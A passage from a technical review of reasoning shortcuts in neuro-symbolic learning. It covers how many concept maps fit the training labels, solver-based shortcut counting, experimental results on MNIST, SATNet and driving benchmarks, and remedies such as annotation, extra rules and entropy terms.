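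By their theorem, an unrestricted extractor can have zero label risk and unlimited concept risk below this maximum. Label risk is the average negative log-probability of the correct label, and concept risk is the same average for the correct concepts. Concept risk can be infinite even if the network is rarely wrong. Suppose a network processes both images together and reads every pair of digits correctly, except that it outputs (1, 0) with certainty for (0, 1). It is right about 99% of the pairs, but gives the correct digits a probability of zero in the other 1%. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the average is infinite too. The theorem therefore establishes only that a shortcut exists, under the same conditions as the proof in the previous section.

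As a scale, knowledge complexity may be more useful than as a threshold. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues found lower shortcut risk when the knowledge base was more complex, both for Abductive Learning and for methods that compute probabilities. But the scale takes no account of the extractor. The table compares four rules when all concept values are equally common and the data contain every combination:

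| Label | Average number excluded | Maximum | Maps that fit, unrestricted extractor | Maps that fit, shared extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 93.3 | 99 | $4.7 \times 10^{78}$ | 1 |
| Whether the first digit is greater | 49.5 | 99 | $1.3 \times 10^{170}$ | 1 |
| XOR of two bits | 2 | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| Whether the number of ones among three bits is odd | 4 | 7 | 65,536 | 1 |

With an unrestricted extractor, labels that compare two digits are far worse supervision than labels that give their sum, as the knowledge complexity suggests. With a shared extractor, either kind of label is enough to identify every digit. XOR rules out a larger share of the possible maximum than the other two yes-or-no labels, but it is the only rule here that leaves a shortcut.

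### One solution or several

All these cases are constraint satisfaction problems, like Sudoku. Each has a set of unknowns, a list of values that each unknown may take, and constraints that the values must satisfy together. For a shared digit classifier, the unknowns are $h(0)$ to $h(9)$, and each kind of training pair adds one equation.

He and Li (2025) show in *A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning* that a task is learnable if and only if the problem derived from it has a unique solution, and they bound the number of examples needed in that case. If there are several solutions, no amount of data guarantees that the network learns the right concepts, and the concept error that remains in the long run depends on how much the solutions differ.

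The disagreement is worth calculating, because a task that fails the criterion can still teach some of its concepts. In MNIST-Half, the task with the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, the three readings that fit the labels are:

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended solution | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

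Every solution classifies 0 and 1 correctly, so a network that fits the labels must have learned those two digits. Both shortcuts misclassify all the other digits. If the four sums are equally common, half of the images show a 0 or a 1, and a network that has learned either shortcut misclassifies the other half.

The criterion covers only concepts that occur in the training data. If no training image shows a 7, the labels don't constrain $h(7)$. According to Marconato and colleagues, He and Li count only the shortcuts that affect the concept error on data like the training data, so a missing 7 wouldn't make the task unlearnable in their sense, although the classifier could still misclassify a 7 if given one later.

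### Counting shortcuts before training

Before training, an engineer can check whether the solution is unique, but doing this by hand is rarely practical. A program called *countrss*, released in 2024 with the benchmark collection rsbench, estimates the number of solutions.

The program represents each concept map as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for every true concept value and a column for every learned one. For red lights and pedestrians, the table has four rows and four columns. The program writes a logical formula that is true exactly when the map gives the correct label on all the training combinations. A table that swaps red lights and pedestrians satisfies the formula. A table that turns "pedestrian" into "no pedestrian" doesn't, because the car would drive on whenever a pedestrian is the only reason to stop. The number of shortcuts is the number of tables that satisfy the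 formula, minus one for the intended map.

Counting the solutions of a large formula exactly takes too long, so countrss uses an approximate counter, whose answer is close to the true number with high probability. Marconato and colleagues explain that the encoding assumes disentanglement, meaning that the extractor processes the parts of the input separately. Without this assumption, the formula would have far more variables than current solvers can handle. The program's main limitation is that it therefore excludes extractors that mix information, such as one network for both digits or a "red light" detector that also responds to pedestrians. If it returned zero for digit addition, that count would be correct for a shared classifier but 78 orders of magnitude too low for a joint one.

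### Searching for a second solution

Certifying a task only requires knowing whether any shortcut exists. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) test this with answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver finds assignments that satisfy stated constraints. Their procedure checks that the intended map satisfies all the constraints, forbids that map, and uses the solver to search for another. Any map the solver returns is a shortcut and shows the engineer which concepts the network might confuse. If there is no other map, the task has no shortcuts of the kind searched for.

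It would be convenient to have a quicker test. An obvious candidate is to try swapping each pair of values, such as 3 and 8, and see whether the constraints still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task without shortcuts must pass this test, but their counterexample shows that passing isn't enough. Three outputs should have the values 0, 1 and 2. The constraints say that the second is one more than the first and the third one more than the second, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2:

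| Assignment | Second follows first | Third follows second |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (intended) | yes | yes |
| 1, 0, 2 (0 and 1 swapped) | no | no |
| 2, 1, 0 (0 and 2 swapped) | no | no |
| 0, 2, 1 (1 and 2 swapped) | no | no |
| 1, 2, 0 (all moved by one) | yes | yes |
| 2, 0, 1 (all moved by two) | yes | yes |

Suppose a shared classifier looks at photographs of two hands playing rock, paper, scissors, and the label records who won. The classifier could call every rock "paper", every paper "scissors" and every scissors "rock", and still get the winner right in every game. Swapping just two of the names would not work, because it would reverse the result of every game between those two.

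The counterexample also shows that linking all the concepts through the constraints is not enough to guarantee a unique solution, since its constraints link all three outputs. Such linking seemed a plausible test because in the toy dataset, 4 and 5 never appear with 3 and 2, so the two groups can go wrong independently. Takemura and colleagues leave open which simple properties of the constraints would guarantee a unique solution.

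They also show that the general problem is hard. One shortcut is enough to prove that a task has shortcuts, and anyone can check it quickly. Proving that none exists is coNP-complete, which means that there is no known method that is fast on every task. On the eight rsbench tasks they tried, however, the solver took about half a second or less:

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, any map | Shortcuts, one-to-one maps only |
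|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |

The standard procedure considers only one-to-one maps, in which no two true values share a learned value. This restriction is serious because ordinary training doesn't prevent a classifier from merging values. For example, MNIST-Half passes the one-to-one test, but a network can still fit its labels by reading both 2 and 4 as 3. The column for any map is therefore the relevant one, and none of the eight tasks has a zero in it.

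The large numbers are also uncertain. The search stopped at 10,000 maps. For the last four tasks, Takemura and colleagues used between two and eight made-up examples instead of the real training data, and they reduced Kandinsky from 18 concepts to eight. More examples can remove shortcuts but not add them, so a zero from a small sample would hold for the full dataset, while a large number might shrink.

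For either test, the engineer has to tell the program which combinations of concepts occur in the training data, but under indirect supervision nobody has recorded them. The safe approach is to list only the combinations that certainly occur. This can make the result too pessimistic, but including combinations that merely ought to occur can produce a zero that the real data don't support.

### How often real tasks qualify

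rsbench collects tasks that have reasoning shortcuts, so its score of zero out of eight isn't an estimate for neuro-symbolic tasks in general. Full MNIST-Addition, the most popular example in the field, qualifies with a shared classifier, but it has an unusual combination of advantages. The input is already divided into objects, all the objects are the same type, researchers pair them at random, and changing any one of them changes the label.

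Tasks that involve reading a row of symbols, such as sums or codes, can plausibly share most of these features, but street scenes have almost none of them. A dashcam frame is a single image, and red lights and pedestrians are different concepts, so one shared classifier can't handle both as it does two digits. Red lights and pedestrians also don't occur independently, since people tend to cross at traffic lights.

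The ambiguity depends on what each detector sees as well as on the rule for stopping. If the red-light detector received only a picture of the traffic signal and the pedestrian detector only a picture of the road, just one of the 27 maps would still fit the labels under the same rule. An empty road under a signal that isn't red means "go", so both detectors must output "no". A red light with an empty road means "stop", and since the pedestrian detector outputs "no" for an empty road, the red-light detector must output "yes". Likewise, a pedestrian under a signal that isn't red means "stop", and since the red-light detector outputs "no" for that signal, the pedestrian detector must output "yes".

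Cutting the traffic signal out of a frame requires a system that can already find traffic signals, which is much of what the detector was supposed to learn. If people in the training data cross only at red lights, the labels don't determine what the pedestrian detector learns, because a detector that never reports anyone fits every label. Even with separate detectors, the green light remains undetermined because the rule ignores it.

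## What trained systems have been found to learn

Counting the maps that fit a set of labels shows only which concepts a network could learn. In experiments, the concepts it actually learns depend heavily on the task, and sometimes on the random starting values.

### Early successes and an early collapse

Learning from sums works on full digit addition. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog gave the right sum for 97.2% of test pairs, compared with 93.5% for a conventional network. With 3,000 pairs, the figures were 92.2% and 78.3%. The DeepProbLog paper does not report single-digit accuracy for this test, but if errors on the two digits are independent, 97.2% accuracy on sums implies about 98.6% accuracy on single digits.

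A second result supports that estimate. When Manhaeve and colleagues reused the classifier to add two-digit numbers, 93.4% of the sums were correct. Each sum involves four digits, so a classifier that reads 98.6% of digits correctly should get about 94.5% of the sums right. The classifier seems to have learned the digits as intended. This is expected on this task, because one classifier reads every image, the pairs are random, and only mapping each digit to itself gives the right sum for every pair.

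The developers also described a failure on inputs of three images, where the third image showed the sum of the first two. The training data contained only true equations, and the network quickly learned to read every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0 is also true.

This task has remarkably little room for error. If the data contain every valid equation, a shared classifier $h$ has to satisfy

$$h(a) + h(b) = h(a+b)$$

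so $h(0) = 0$, $h(2) = 2h(1)$, and so on up to $h(9) = 9h(1)$. Since no output can exceed 9, $h(1)$ must be 0 or 1. Exactly two maps fit, the intended one and the one that reads everything as 0, and training went to the wrong one.

The formula for the pushes on the logits suggests why. Suppose an untrained classifier gives every digit a probability of one tenth. There are 55 valid equations. The digit 0 can be the first number in ten of them, the second number in ten and the sum in one, while 9 can be the first number in one, the second in one and the sum in ten. Averaged over the three images, 0 has a share of 21/165, or 12.7%, and 9 has a share of 12/165, or 7.3%. The first steps therefore raise the score for 0 more than for any other digit, whatever the images show, and after that the preference reinforces itself. (A penalty for always giving the same answer cured the collapse once the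 developers gave it enough weight.)

In their experiment with two coins, labelled only "same" or "different", no solution has such an advantage. Four solutions fit equally well, because either network can handle either coin and both networks can swap heads and tails. Of the 44 runs that reached a solution, 11 reached the intended one, as expected by chance.

In a simplified poker game, the developers trained the system ten times on pictures of cards, mostly labelled with the chances of winning, losing or drawing. Six runs learned to recognise every card. The other four mixed up some cards, for instance by swapping queens and aces or reading both queens and kings as kings.

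### The SATNet dispute

SATNet, a system from 2019, learns the rules as well as the concepts. It contains a solver that looks for the output satisfying as many constraints as possible, and training adjusts those constraints. In its best-known test, Visual Sudoku, the system has to complete a Sudoku board whose given digits are handwritten. SATNet solved 63.2% of the boards, while conventional networks solved none. *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021) calls this a significant breakthrough.

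SATNet's breakthrough on Sudoku boards with image inputs depended on training labels that accidentally revealed the digits in the images. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2020) traced the leak to SATNet's published code. The labels covered the whole board, including the given cells, where the correct output is the digit in the image. In effect, SATNet first learned to read digits from direct annotations and then learned Sudoku from the results. When the labels for the given cells were removed, it solved 0% of the boards. SATNet did learn to solve Sudoku puzzles with ordinary symbols, but it failed even easy tests with images unless the researchers configured it carefully.

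Topan and colleagues attribute SATNet's drop to 0% to local optima. SATNet had to learn the rules while learning to read the digits, and many wrong readings can each be combined with rules to match. This failure differs from a reasoning shortcut, which gets the labels right. The training data did contain enough information to identify the digits. If the empty cells of a row should contain 2, 5 and 7, the given cells must show the other six digits, so someone who knew the rules could work out what every image shows by comparing many boards.

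The system reached 64.8% without the leaked labels because, before any Sudoku training, a separate network sorted the images into nine groups by appearance alone, with about 95% accuracy. The classifier started from these groups, and training on the puzzles then only had to match each group to a numeral. Most of the information about what each numeral looks like therefore came from the images rather than from the rules or the labels.

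### The same data with two kinds of extractor

A more systematic test by Marconato and colleagues used two tasks whose training data contain every combination of concepts. One was digit addition. The other was the three-bit task, where the label is 1 if the number of ones is odd, and the extractor received the bits themselves as input instead of pictures. For each method, they trained networks from different starting values until 30 of them gave the correct labels a likelihood of at least 0.95. They then counted how many of those near-perfect predictors had learned a shortcut:

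| Task | What the extractor processes | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bits | All bits together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three bits | Each bit separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Digit addition | Both images together | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Digit addition | Each image separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(No whole number of runs out of 30 gives 82.9%, so the count for the Semantic Loss was probably slightly different.)

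The rows with 0% agree with the theory, since a shared extractor has only one map that fits either task. A joint extractor, which reads both images together, has about $4.7 \times 10^{78}$ maps that fit the sums, so a random choice among them would almost certainly not produce the intended one. Yet one DeepProbLog run in 30 and roughly one Semantic Loss run in six avoided a shortcut. Training must have some bias towards the intended digits here, presumably because ten shapes are easier to learn than a hundred unrelated pairs. The three-bit task has no shapes to recognise, and none of its joint extractors avoided a shortcut, although only 65,536 maps fit. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) had already reported that DeepProbLog failed in the same way on this task, but gave no count of runs.

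### When the training data omit most pairs

Separate processing isn't enough when the data leave out too many combinations. MNIST-EvenOdd contains only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits: 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 4 + 8 and 2 + 8, the odd pairs 1 + 5, 1 + 9, 3 + 9 and 3 + 7, and the same pairs in reverse order. MNIST-AddMul contains only three pairs, and the label is either their sum or their product. Marconato and colleagues trained each method ten times on each task, with every image processed separately. The table gives the average F1 scores out of 100, first for labels and then for concepts:

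| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| MNIST-AddMul, sums | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| MNIST-AddMul, products | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |

A concept score near zero is much worse than random guessing, which would be right about a tenth of the time. These networks had learned to misidentify digits systematically. Networks trained on products do better than those trained on sums because fewer pairs of digits share a product, but with the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, they still never classify one of the digits correctly.

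For MNIST-EvenOdd, one can calculate how far the result departs from a random choice. The even pairs form a chain, 0–6–4–8–2, in which an error on one digit forces an equal and opposite error on the next. The five even digits are therefore either all right or all wrong, and only six assignments keep every digit between 0 and 9. The odd digits form a similar chain, 5–1–9–3–7, which also has six possible assignments. Together the chains allow 36 maps, the intended one and the 35 shortcuts that the solver of Takemura, Inoue and Nishino found. Ten of the shortcuts get half the digits right, and 25 get every digit wrong.

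The Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks both fit nearly all the labels, but their average concept scores of 0.2 and 0.3 are too low for even one run in ten to have got half the digits right. Both must therefore have got all ten digits wrong in practically all 20 runs. If training picked among the 36 maps at random, the chance of that would be $(25/36)^{20}$, or less than one in a thousand. So on this task, training seems to have favoured maps that get every digit wrong.

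### When the labels suffice and training still fails

In MNIST-Half, which contains only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, digit accuracy can help distinguish a learned shortcut from failed training. Every mapping that fits the labels reads 0 and 1 correctly, and a shortcut misreads 2, 3 and 4. Zeros and ones make up 41.2% of the images of the digits 0 to 4 in the standard MNIST test set, so a network that fits the labels through a shortcut should classify about 41% of these images correctly.

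In 2026, Takemura and Inoue trained several existing systems on this task, ten times each, using 10,000 examples and the same small convolutional network. NeurASP, which connects a network to an answer set solver, classified 41.1% of the digits correctly, the accuracy expected from a shortcut. Logic Tensor Networks and the Semantic Loss both scored 19.1%, which is the share of images that are zeros, so they had probably learned to label every image 0. DeepProbLog scored 0.2%.

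DeepProbLog's failure here was not a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense, because a network that classifies only 0.2% of digits correctly has not even fitted 0 + 0 = 0. Takemura and Inoue, however, interpret the low scores as a sign that the systems struggle to escape from shortcuts. The digit scores alone don't show how often the predicted sums were right.

Adding the sum 0 + 2 to the training data fixes the digit 2, and the other two sums fix 3 and 4, so only the intended map fits. With this addition, NeurASP's accuracy rose to 97.4% when its program listed the permitted pairs of digits one by one, but with the more compact program it stayed at 41.1% until the data also included 0 + 3 or 0 + 4. Even with all three extra sums, DeepProbLog remained at 0.2% and Logic Tensor Networks at 19.1%, and the Semantic Loss reached only 27.1%.

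Identifiability guarantees apply only to networks that fit the data perfectly, so they don't cover a network that never comes close. Still, the DeepProbLog result is hard to reconcile with its performance on full addition. Every system used the same learning rate and made only five passes through the data, and other settings might have changed the ranking.

### Labels that give only a remainder

In another experiment by Takemura and Inoue, the label is the remainder when the sum of two digits is divided by some number $k$. With $k = 7$, swapping 0 with 7, 1 with 8, or 2 with 9 never changes the label, so even a perfectly trained network can't learn to tell those digits apart from the labels. If a network learned the correct remainder for every image and then picked randomly among the digits with that remainder, it would get about $k$ out of ten digits right.

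The table compares this expectation with the digit accuracy that Takemura and Inoue measured. Each figure is an average over ten runs with 25,600 training pairs:

| $k$ | Correct remainder plus a guess | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 9.2% | 5.9% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 30% | 29.2% | 25.5% | 25.2% |
| 4 | 40% | 39.2% | 35.0% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 50% | 11.9% | 16.7% | 9.9% |
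| 6 | 60% | 55.8% | 58.2% | 52.2% |
| 7 | 70% | 71.3% | 63.8% | 63.9% |
| 8 | 80% | 78.8% | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| 9 | 90% | 89.5% | 88.0% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 3.1% | 8.8% | 10.1% |

Apart from 2, 5 and 10, DeepProbLog follows the expected figures closely. It appears to learn what the labels determine and to do no better than chance on the rest. A bias towards the intended digits would have pushed the scores above the second column. (Giving all the digits with one remainder the same name produces the same score as guessing, so the table doesn't reveal whether the networks merged them or shuffled them.)

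Takemura and Inoue attribute the poor results for small $k$ to ambiguous labels, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DeepProbLog scores worst at $k = 10$, where the labels are least ambiguous. The three values with poor results are exactly those that divide ten. For these values, if an untrained network gives all ten digits equal probability, every remainder is equally likely whatever digit the other image shows, so the gradient on every logit is zero. With $k = 9$, two digits leave the remainder 0 and only one leaves each of the others, and this imbalance is enough to start the training. Real networks don't begin with exactly equal probabilities, but they may begin close enough for the gradient to be very small.

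The case $k = 10$ also has a shortcut. A network that reads every digit $d$ as $(d + 5) \bmod 10$ gets every digit wrong, but each sum changes by ten or not at all, so its last digit stays the same. A network that always predicted the same digit would be right about 10% of the time, so DeepProbLog's digit accuracy of 3.1% suggests that many of its runs ended up at or near this mapping.

### The missing 6

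Takemura and Inoue tested the digit classifier that has to learn 6 from a rule about upside-down 9s, training each system ten times with labels for only the other nine digits. DeepProbLog, NeurASP and the Semantic Loss recognised none of the 6s in the test set. They still satisfied the rule, because they did not classify 94% to 100% of the rotated 6s as 9, compared with only 33% for a network trained without the rule. Overall accuracy hides the problem, since DeepProbLog still classified 87.2% of all digits correctly.

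DeepStochLog, a related system that uses probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7% of the 6s. When the missing digit was 9 and the rule referred to upside-down 6s, it recognised 96.2% of the 9s. But in that version, the trained network classified only 1% of the rotated 9s as 6s. This means the rule's condition was almost never true, so it isn't clear how the rule could have taught the network to recognise a 9.

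### From digits to street scenes

MNIST-EvenOdd and MNIST-Half belong to rsbench, the 2024 benchmark collection that also includes the counting program. Its other tasks include logic puzzles about coloured shapes (Kandinsky patterns) and rendered objects (CLE4EVR, based on the CLEVR dataset), and driving decisions from real photographs (BDD-OIA) or synthetic scenes (SDD-OIA). Marconato and colleagues note in the 2026 overview that the true concepts fully determine the label in all of these tasks, so an incomplete rule can't be the reason a network learns a wrong concept.

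Shortcuts remain common in recent baselines. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, report that standard DeepProbLog, without the remedy they propose, has a concept F1 score of 4% on MNIST-EvenOdd and 25% on Kand-Logic, the task with coloured shapes.

The 2026 overview concludes that shortcuts arise naturally in neuro-symbolic benchmarks, but that how often they occur in real applications is hard to estimate. Takemura and Inoue caution that their results on handwritten digits may not hold for real images.

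BDD-OIA provides the main evidence from real photographs. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog ten times on its four driving actions and tested all 21 concepts. For comparison, they also trained an extractor on the concept annotations and used DeepProbLog only to apply the rules:

| Training | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4 ± 0.1 | 39.4 ± 6.2 |
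| Concept annotations only | 64.8 ± 0.2 | 60.3 ± 0.1 |

The concept score of 39.4 is better than it looks, because even training with full annotations reaches only 60.3. Some of the annotations are poor, since many frames that call for a left turn lack the concepts that would justify one. Indirect supervision therefore lowers the concept score by about 21 points here, whereas on MNIST-EvenOdd it fails almost completely. The label score of 71.4 is also far from perfect, so the formal definition of a reasoning shortcut applies only loosely.

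The network with the worse concepts makes better driving decisions, by almost seven points. When training doesn't require the concept variables to match their names, the network can use them to encode any information that helps predict the action. Comparing the two systems only by their driving decisions would therefore favor the one with less reliable explanations.

Across the ten runs, the standard deviation (the figure after the ± sign) was 0.1 points for labels and 6.2 for concepts. Different starting values led to networks that drive about equally well but identify different things in the same picture.

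The effect of network size is largely unknown, because these comparisons change the task or the reasoner and keep the network small. A larger network could make a joint extractor's shortcuts easier to learn, or it could learn the visual differences between people and traffic lights sooner. The evidence for pretraining is clearer. In SATNet, first sorting the digits by appearance raised accuracy from 0% to 64.8%. That result may not carry over to street scenes, because a scene with a pedestrian, a cyclist and two traffic lights doesn't fall into neat groups as the ten handwritten digits do.

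## Ways to steer the network towards the intended concepts

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues trace reasoning shortcuts to four features of a task: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective, and the set of maps that the extractor can express. Every remedy changes at least one of them. Some remedies require someone to supply additional information about the concepts, while others only make certain maps harder or impossible to learn.

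MNIST-EvenOdd, the addition task with 16 training pairs, is a convenient test because two whole numbers, $s$ and $t$, describe all its solutions. A shared classifier gets every training sum right if it adds $s$ to the labels 0, 2 and 4, subtracts $s$ from 6 and 8, adds $t$ to 1 and 3, and subtracts $t$ from 5, 7 and 9. Each number can be anything from 0 to 5, which gives the 36 maps counted earlier. The intended map has $s = t = 0$.

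### Annotating some of the concepts

The most direct remedy is to annotate the concepts in some training examples and add a penalty for getting them wrong:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} - \lambda \sum_{(x,g)\in A} \log p_\theta(g \mid x)$$

Here $A$ is the annotated set, $g$ the true concepts and $\lambda$ a positive weight. On MNIST-EvenOdd, annotating two digits is enough in theory to rule out every shortcut. If a classifier reads 4 and 9 correctly, then $s = 0$ and $t = 0$ respectively, and the sums then determine the other eight digits.

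Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated every 4 and every 9 in the training data, which meant that no shortcut was a perfect solution, but the networks still did not learn the intended concepts. The concept F1 score was 1% for DeepProbLog, 22% for the Semantic Loss and 12% for Logic Tensor Networks. DeepProbLog classified only 1% of all digits correctly, although about a quarter of the images show a 4 or a 9, so it had not learned even the annotated digits. It also predicted only 75% of the sums correctly, so training had ended in an imperfect solution.

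Annotating one concept helps less when the rules don't then determine other concepts. For example, 27 maps fit the stopping rule with two concepts and an unrestricted extractor. Annotating all the frames that show a pedestrian and no red light fixes the network's output for only those frames, which leaves nine maps, including one that reports only a red light when the frame contains both. Annotating each further "stop" combination divides the number by three, so removing the last shortcut requires annotating all three. Marconato and colleagues point out that in the worst case, people would have to annotate every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. An extractor that processes objects separately avoids this, because what it learns about a digit in one pair applies to that digit in every pair.

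The annotations also have to use each concept in the same sense as the rules. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two frames from BDD-OIA in which people are crossing the road in front of the car. The annotators marked "person" in the frame where the pedestrians are the only reason to stop, but not in the one where the traffic light is also red. In this dataset, "person" seems to mean something like "person who explains the stop", so a network trained on these annotations has to use the whole scene to predict the label, not just the pedestrians.

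### Adding rules

A second remedy is to add a rule that the unintended maps would break. For the driving example, Marconato and colleagues suggest the rule that a red light and a green light can't be on together. If the network labels pedestrians as red lights, it will label a frame with a pedestrian and a green light as having both lights on, which the new rule forbids.

This works only if the network recognises green lights, which the stopping rule does not train it to do. Suppose the training data contain all six combinations of the three concepts that obey the new rule. An unrestricted extractor then has $6^4 \times 2^2 = 5{,}184$ maps that fit the labels without the rule and $4^4 \times 2^2 = 1{,}024$ with it. One of these 1,024 maps reports a red light whenever there is a reason to stop and never reports a green light or a pedestrian. It satisfies the new rule in the trivial way that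 Takemura and Inoue describe, by never making both parts of the forbidden combination true. Combining the rule with a few annotated green lights would probably help more than using either alone.

Adding a rule requires no labelling, but someone has to know which confusion to prevent and find a true statement that prevents it. Digit addition has no room for an extra rule, because changing the rule would change what addition means. Marconato and colleagues list no benchmark evaluation of this remedy.

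### Training on several tasks at once

If two tasks use the same concepts, a network can train on both, and a map has to fit both sets of labels. Whether this helps depends on the second task. The two-equation example, with $4 + 5 = 9$ and $3 + 2 = 5$, has 60 maps that fit. Marconato and colleagues consider adding a label for whether the first digit is greater than the second, and alternatively a label for the product:

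| Labels for each pair | Maps that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is greater | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

With the "greater than" label, a classifier can still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. The overview incorrectly states that sum and product together leave only the intended map. A classifier that swaps 4 and 5, or 2 and 3, still gets the right sum and product, because neither depends on the order of the digits. For example, 4 and 5 give a sum of 9 and a product of 20 in either order. The product determines which two digits are in each pair, and the "greater than" label, though weak by itself, then determines their order.

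In driving, a useful second task might be to predict whether an ambulance could proceed, which it may do whenever there is no pedestrian, whatever the traffic light shows. Of the 27 maps for the stopping rule, four fit the labels for both tasks. All four identify pedestrians correctly, and they differ only in whether they indicate a red light when a pedestrian is present. But someone now has to label every frame for whether an ambulance could proceed, which under this rule is equivalent to annotating pedestrians directly.

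### Processing objects separately

Processing each object separately with a shared extractor needs no annotations, and the earlier proofs showed that it removes every shortcut from full digit addition. It still allows shortcuts that relabel every object by the same rule, such as flipping both bits in the XOR task.

The logic puzzle Kand-Logic has many shortcuts of this kind. Each input consists of three pictures with three objects each. The concepts are each object's shape (square, circle or triangle) and colour (red, yellow or blue). The label is "yes" if the three pictures follow the same pattern in shape or the same pattern in colour, where a pattern is all the same, two the same, or all different. The rule only compares shapes with shapes and colours with colours, so all six ways of assigning the colour names give the same labels, as do all six ways of assigning the shape names. Exchanging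 the roles of shape and colour also leaves the labels unchanged. Even with unlimited data and separate networks for shape and colour, at least $2 \times 6 \times 6 = 72$ maps fit.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's results agree with this. DeepProbLog's concept F1 score on Kand-Logic was 26% when it processed each object separately, and 25% when it also had separate branches for shape and colour. After training on a few annotated objects, the same networks scored 58% without the separate branches and 91% with them. So the separate branches helped a great deal on this task, but only after the annotations had established which network output stood for which concept.

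Processing objects separately requires a way to find them. For Kand-Logic, the researchers had to train an object detector first, and street scenes would need one too.

### Reconstructing the input

Another remedy adds a second network, a *decoder*, trained to redraw the input from the concepts. If the extractor outputs 3 for both 3s and 8s, its output doesn't determine which digit to draw, and the reconstruction loss stays high. Reconstruction therefore penalises merging concepts but not swapping them. If the extractor consistently outputs 8 for 3s and 3 for 8s, the decoder learns to draw a 3 when it receives an 8.

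On MNIST-EvenOdd, a perfect decoder would rule out 34 of the 35 shortcuts. The remaining one, with $s = t = 5$, swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9, so it gets every digit wrong but loses no information.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia found that reconstruction did not prevent merging in practice. Concept F1 scores were between 1% and 7%. DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks all had a collapse score of 0.70, which means that each used only three of the ten digits. The Semantic Loss network predicted nearly all the sums correctly but nearly all the digits incorrectly. Exactly two of the 36 maps use three digits. One assigns every image a 3, 5 or 7, and the other assigns every image a 2, 4 or 6. Every digit is wrong under both maps, so the Semantic Loss network had very likely learned one of them.

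A decoder usually needs some information about handwriting style, since people write the same digit in many ways. If the style variables can also carry the digit's shape, the decoder can redraw all ten kinds of digit well even though the concept merges them into three values. This is only a guess about these particular networks, but it is a weakness of the method in general, because the argument against merging assumes that the digit's identity reaches the decoder only through the concept.

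*Contrastive learning* resembles reconstruction but needs no decoder. It trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image, such as shifted or slightly rotated ones, and different representations to different images. This should make it harder for the network to merge digits that look different, and should stop it from splitting one digit in two because of its position in the frame. It can't prevent a swap, since exchanging two names doesn't change which images are close together. Marconato and colleagues list no benchmark results for contrastive learning as a remedy for shortcuts, and no guarantee that it reduces their number.

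### Spreading the predictions

*Entropy maximisation* is the cheapest of these remedies. It rewards the network for using all the concept values about equally often over a batch of examples:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_d \bar p_d \log \bar p_d$$

where $\bar p_d$ is the average probability that the network gives to the digit $d$. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the intended map has an entropy of 2.25, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten digits. The map that reads everything as 3, 5 or 7 has an entropy of only 1.08. The swap of 0 with 5, 1 with 6 and so on has exactly the same entropy as the intended map, because in this dataset the two digits in each swapped pair are equally common.

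The entropy term raised concept F1 from 5% to 55% with Logic Tensor Networks, but F1 fell from 4% to 1% with both DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss. Part of the reason may be that Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave the term ten times as much weight in Logic Tensor Networks as in DeepProbLog.

The method assumes that the true concepts are about equally common. Three of the 21 concepts in BDD-OIA occur in fewer than 1% of the training frames, so rewarding a network for predicting them more often would reward false positives.

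*Smoothing* spreads out the prediction for each individual input, so that the network is never certain of any combination of concepts. One way to do this is to divide the logits by a number called the temperature. For example, a temperature of 4 turns logits of 4 and 0 into 1 and 0, which lowers the first option's probability from 0.98 to 0.73. Yang and colleagues (2024) prove that smoothing limits the risk from shortcuts. But they measure risk as an average of negative log-probabilities, so if no probability can fall below 0.01, the risk can't exceed 4.6, even if the network gets every concept wrong. Marconato and colleagues add that smoothing excludes only deterministic shortcuts. If a red light and a pedestrian both mean "stop", the network can still divide its probability between them in every frame.

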